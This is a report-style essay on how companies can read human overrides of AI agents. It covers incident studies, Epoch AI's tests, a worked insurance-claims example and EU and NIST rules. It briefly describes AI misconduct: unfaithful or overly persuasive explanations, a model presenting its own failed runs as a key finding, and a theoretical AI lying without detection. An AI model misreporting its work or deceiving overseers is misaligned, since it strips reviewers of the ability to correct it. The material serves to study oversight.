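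For each trait, GPT-5 then judged whether the AI had shown the trait that workers did not want, and whether the incident would still have happened if the AI had shown the opposite trait. For example, when a legal research tool invented court cases, GPT-5 could answer that the tool was too imaginative and that a practical one would not have caused the problem. By this method, 179 of the 214 incidents (83.6%) involved at least one mismatch that contributed to the incident.

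The most common mismatch was between *basic* and *precise*, which appeared in 58.8% of the mismatched tasks. Nearly any wrong answer is imprecise, and few workers would ask for imprecision, so a large part of the 83% may only reflect that the incidents came from a database of AI mistakes. The study also has no comparison group of systems that never caused an incident. If those systems were just as often "basic", the mismatch would explain little about why the others failed.

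Using a language model to classify the incidents adds further uncertainty. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues compared its classifications with those of two researchers using *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The model scored 0.66 on identifying which incidents had happened at work with the first version of their instructions. They revised the instructions after looking at its errors, and the score on the same 100 incidents rose to 0.85. That score probably overstates accuracy on new incidents, because they had fitted the revision to those 100. About 23% of incidents happened at work, so even at 0.85 the model and the researchers would disagree on about 5 in every 100.

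For the questions about causes, the two researchers read GPT-5's answers and marked whether they agreed. The resulting kappa was 0.90, but people are more likely to accept a plausible answer they have just read than to arrive at it themselves. Both the model and the researchers had only news stories, which seldom describe the software's configuration or what its users tried first, and neither could observe what would have happened with a different system. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish causation and that the database is skewed towards newsworthy American cases.

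The study also attributes 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers, although its counts (293 of 378) give 78%. This attribution is based on a survey of 197 developers, who did not build the systems in the incidents. If these developers preferred a trait that workers did not want, the study treats the trait as a deliberate design choice.

The results are more useful as a list of things to ask about. In law, the typical complaint was that systems made things up where lawyers needed established sources. In human resources, systems gave fast, final decisions where staff needed explanations they could challenge. In one incident, a system that decided when to send out engineers sometimes raised false alarms. The automation team "was unable to turn off the bot", according to a report the study quotes, so the system's override rate would have been zero despite the false alarms.

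### When the agent is more capable than its user

In many of the cases so far, a skilled worker could plausibly judge the machine's output. An agent that knows more than its user about most of a task changes what a disagreement means. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user is right with probability $u$, the agent is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. Then

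$$P(\text{user is right} \mid \text{they disagree}) = \frac{u(1-a)}{u(1-a) + a(1-u)}$$

A user might be right 80% of the time about how a tax rule works, and the agent 95%. When they disagree, the user is right only 17% of the time. The same user might be right 95% of the time about what a particular client will accept, and the agent 70%, so the user is right in 89% of those disagreements. We can learn very little about either kind of question from an override rate that combines them.

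Disputes about facts and methods can often be settled with a quick check. In 1,000 tax questions, this user and agent would disagree 230 times, with the user right in 40 cases and the agent in 190. Letting every override stand would introduce 190 errors, and forbidding overrides would leave 40 uncorrected. Looking up the rule in the 230 disputed cases would avoid both kinds of error. The user's objections would be valuable even though most were wrong, because they would identify which answers to look up.

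When nobody can easily check whether the user or the agent is right, a company can ask a second expert, try the agent's method on a small scale or wait for the outcome. Asking the agent to defend itself is less reliable. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give explanations that do not reflect what drove their actions, and a more capable agent may just be better at arguing. A user who withdraws an objection after such an argument may still have been right.

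Goals, standards and local conditions are different because the correct answer depends partly on what somebody wants or on facts that nobody gave the agent. The user usually knows more about these than the agent does, but not always. For example, a salesperson may reject a cautious contract that the company's lawyers insisted on. An investigator should therefore ask whose goal an override served. In a third group of overrides, the user rejects work because it is too long or unfamiliar to review. These overrides are evidence that the work is hard to check, but not that it is wrong.

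In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested how well six models could do its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It gave them 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and staff graded the results by hand against the standards they apply to each other's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

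Two failures from that test show the difference between the kinds of error. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples to follow but drew a chart cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer could reject that chart even if everything in it were true. GPT-6 Astra made an error of method when it ran an experiment on other models. It allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

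A user who assumed the more capable party was right about methods might have published that finding. Opening a few of the empty runs would probably have revealed the mistake. High average ability therefore justifies checking a user's objection to a method before acting on it, but not ignoring it.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of ability. So a model can lead on general ability and still fall short of what a particular employer wants.

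Epoch is a single employer with a small set of tasks, and its graders had a stake in whether AI can do their jobs. But they were willing to hand over some of their work. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Freelance work shows the same combination of low acceptance and rapid change. The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge an agent's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's, on projects such as architecture and video. The best agent reached 15.8% in July 2026, up from 2.5% when the index began, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Rejecting most of that work would have been reasonable, but rejections of earlier agents' work would be poor evidence about later agents, so a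 company needs to start a new count of rejections whenever it changes the model.

### A deployment with numbers

Suppose an insurer introduces an agent to settle household claims. It reads the claim and the policy, requests missing documents, works out the payment, arranges repairs and drafts a letter. A claims handler checks the result before anything goes out. The software assigns claims to handlers at random and sends every claim to the agent first. (A company where staff could choose would also need to record the jobs they never gave to the agent.)

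Before the launch, the insurer finds out how often handlers change work that has nothing wrong with it in particular. It gives them 200 files that colleagues prepared by hand, without saying who prepared them, and they change 24, or 12%. That becomes the baseline $b$. With $n$ claims of some kind in a week, the insurer will investigate if the override rate exceeds

$$b + 3\sqrt{\frac{b(1-b)}{n}}$$

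The second term allows for chance variation. The limit is 20% for water damage, which has 150 claims a week, and 15.3% for all other claims, which total 850 a week. The baseline comes from 200 files and could be wrong by 4 or 5 points, so crossing the limit is only a reason to investigate. An unexplained fall in overrides also triggers a review, as does any single error that could seriously harm a customer.

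In the first four weeks, the agent completes 4,000 claims. An override here means the handler interrupted the agent, changed its result or redid the claim.

| Claims | Handlers | Number | Overridden | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water damage | Experienced | 360 | 198 | 55% |
| Water damage | New | 240 | 48 | 20% |
| All others | Experienced | 2,040 | 306 | 15% |
| All others | New | 1,360 | 204 | 15% |

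The overall rate is 19%. Water damage is at 41%, while the other claims are just below their limit. The insurer has also asked handlers to give a reason for each override by choosing from a short menu, with room for a few words. The menu lists the five types of override described earlier, plus "wrong fact or calculation" and "can't tell whether this is right". Experienced handlers mention damp in 132 of their 198 overrides on water damage. The agent approves redecoration from photographs, but a wall can look dry while the plaster behind it is still wet. Before approving it, handlers ask the contractor for a moisture reading, which the agent can't access.

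That explanation is plausible, but the experienced handlers could share a habit of delaying repairs unnecessarily. The insurer therefore has two senior reviewers examine a sample of overridden and accepted claims without knowing who handled them. For water damage, they find that experienced handlers were right in 51 of 60 sampled overrides, and new handlers in 41 of all 48 of theirs. Among accepted claims, they find faults in 4 of 50 from experienced handlers and 20 of 50 from new ones. Scaling up these results gives an estimate for all 600 claims.

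| Water damage | Experienced handlers | New handlers |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and overridden | 168 | 41 |
| Faulty but accepted | 13 | 77 |
| Share of all claims that were faulty | 50% | 49% |
| Share of faulty claims caught | 93% | 35% |

The agent was wrong about half the time for both groups, and the rates should match if the software assigned claims at random. The new handlers overrode less because they missed most of the faults. Their override rate of 20% would have stayed below the limit of about 25% for a typical week of 60 claims. An insurer with only new handlers would have had no warning from overrides, so it also needs a limit on faults in accepted work, say 5%.

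New users who reject less of an agent's work than skilled users do aren't always careless. In the Alibaba experiment, Ni and colleagues found that the assistant helped lower-rated staff most, so those staff had good reason to reject less of its work. The insurer can tell carelessness from justified trust only because it checked the accepted claims.

For the other claims, reviewers find faults in 6 of 150 accepted results (4%) and judge only 24 of 60 overrides correct. Many of the other 36 are changes to the wording of letters. The insurer could let handlers edit the letter without reopening the claim, and then stop counting those edits as overrides of the payment.

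None of this works if handlers think an override will be held against them. The insurer stores codes instead of names, sends the reasons to a team with no role in appraisals, and leaves override rates out of performance targets. It also tells handlers what it did about their reports, because an experienced handler who types "damp" twenty times and gets no response will probably stop typing it.

### Narrowing or withdrawing the agent

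To decide what to do about each kind of claim, the insurer can compare the time the agent saves with the extra faults it lets through. Let $s$ be the value of the time saved per claim, $f_A$ and $f_H$ the shares of claims that go out faulty with the agent and without it, and $L$ the average cost of a fault. The agent is worth using for that kind of claim if

$$s > L\,(f_A - f_H)$$

Suppose a claim takes 45 minutes by hand, checking the agent's result takes 15, and an override adds another 45. Time is worth $40 an hour, a fault costs $600, and handlers working alone send out 3% of claims with faults.

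| | All other claims | Water damage |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved per claim | 23 minutes, worth $15.50 | 12 minutes, worth $7.70 |
| Faulty claims sent out with the agent | 3.4% | 15% |
| Cost of the extra faults per claim | $2.40 | $72 |

The agent should stop settling water damage claims but keep settling the others. Giving all the water damage claims to experienced handlers wouldn't make the agent worth using on them. These handlers catch nearly every fault, but they override the agent so often that it saves only about five minutes a claim, worth $3.50, and the few extra faults cost about as much.

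The insurer can keep using the agent on water damage claims to collect documents and check the policy, but take away its permission to approve repairs. If it then connects the agent to the moisture readings, it can replay the 600 old claims and see whether the agent's decisions now match the reviewers'. Handlers would still check a sample of new claims closely, because the old ones include only the faults that somebody has already found. Where a mistake would be easy to reverse, a randomised test of overrides would give stronger evidence.

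In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) give a mathematical reason for narrowing an AI system that might be misaligned. In their model, a doctor decides whom to treat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The doctor knows that 25% of patients need treatment and gives the AI one extra fact, which divides the patients into groups of 1% and 99%.

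The AI may lie about how the fact relates to treatment, but its claims have to agree with the known 25%. The most it can claim about the larger group is that about 25% of them need treatment, which is too few to persuade the doctor to treat them all. But it can claim that everyone in the smaller group needs treatment. The doctor gains 1 per 100 patients if this is true, and loses 1 per 100 if nobody in that group needs treatment. Limiting the share of cases the AI can influence has capped both the damage and the benefit.

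The cap depends on having a clear default. If 50% of patients needed treatment, the AI could claim that a slight majority of the group of 99% needed it and get all of them treated. In the model, a designer who grows more worried about misalignment withdraws the AI one subgroup at a time, starting where the right decision is already clear from the known facts and ending where the need for treatment is close to 50%. The model assumes an AI that either helps perfectly or does as much harm as it can without being detected, which is a harsher case than the insurer's missing moisture readings. The model suggests that narrowing the agent's role is safest where the company can work reliably without it.

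Withdrawing the agent completely makes more sense when its faults appear in more than one kind of case. If the reviewers had found serious faults in accepted claims of every type, the insurer would have had no obvious part of the agent's work to remove. Complete withdrawal would also make more sense if the agent had misreported what it did or acted outside its permissions, because handlers' approvals would then have rested on false information. A company that withdraws an agent needs people who can still do the work, so the insurer might keep sending a few claims straight to its handlers.

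### What the law and official guidance say about overrides

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, managing workers and deciding on loans. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can decide not to use them, disregard or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or similar control. The design must also enable overseers to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

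These duties do not apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, many coding and office agents will fall outside the high-risk category. The insurer's agent would too, since the Act's insurance category covers only pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies.

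The Act sets no acceptable override rate and does not require companies to find out whether overrides were right. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. A bank could formally comply by giving its staff an override button but no time to use it. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, but an employee who reports only that an agent does poor work may not qualify.

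The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework advises organisations to assign responsibility for overriding or deactivating systems that don't perform in line with their intended use, and to plan how they will monitor systems after deployment. Those plans should include ways to collect and evaluate users' input, and arrangements for "appeal and override", incident response and decommissioning. This covers most of the insurer's procedure in outline, but NIST leaves each organisation to choose its own baseline, sample size and threshold for withdrawal.
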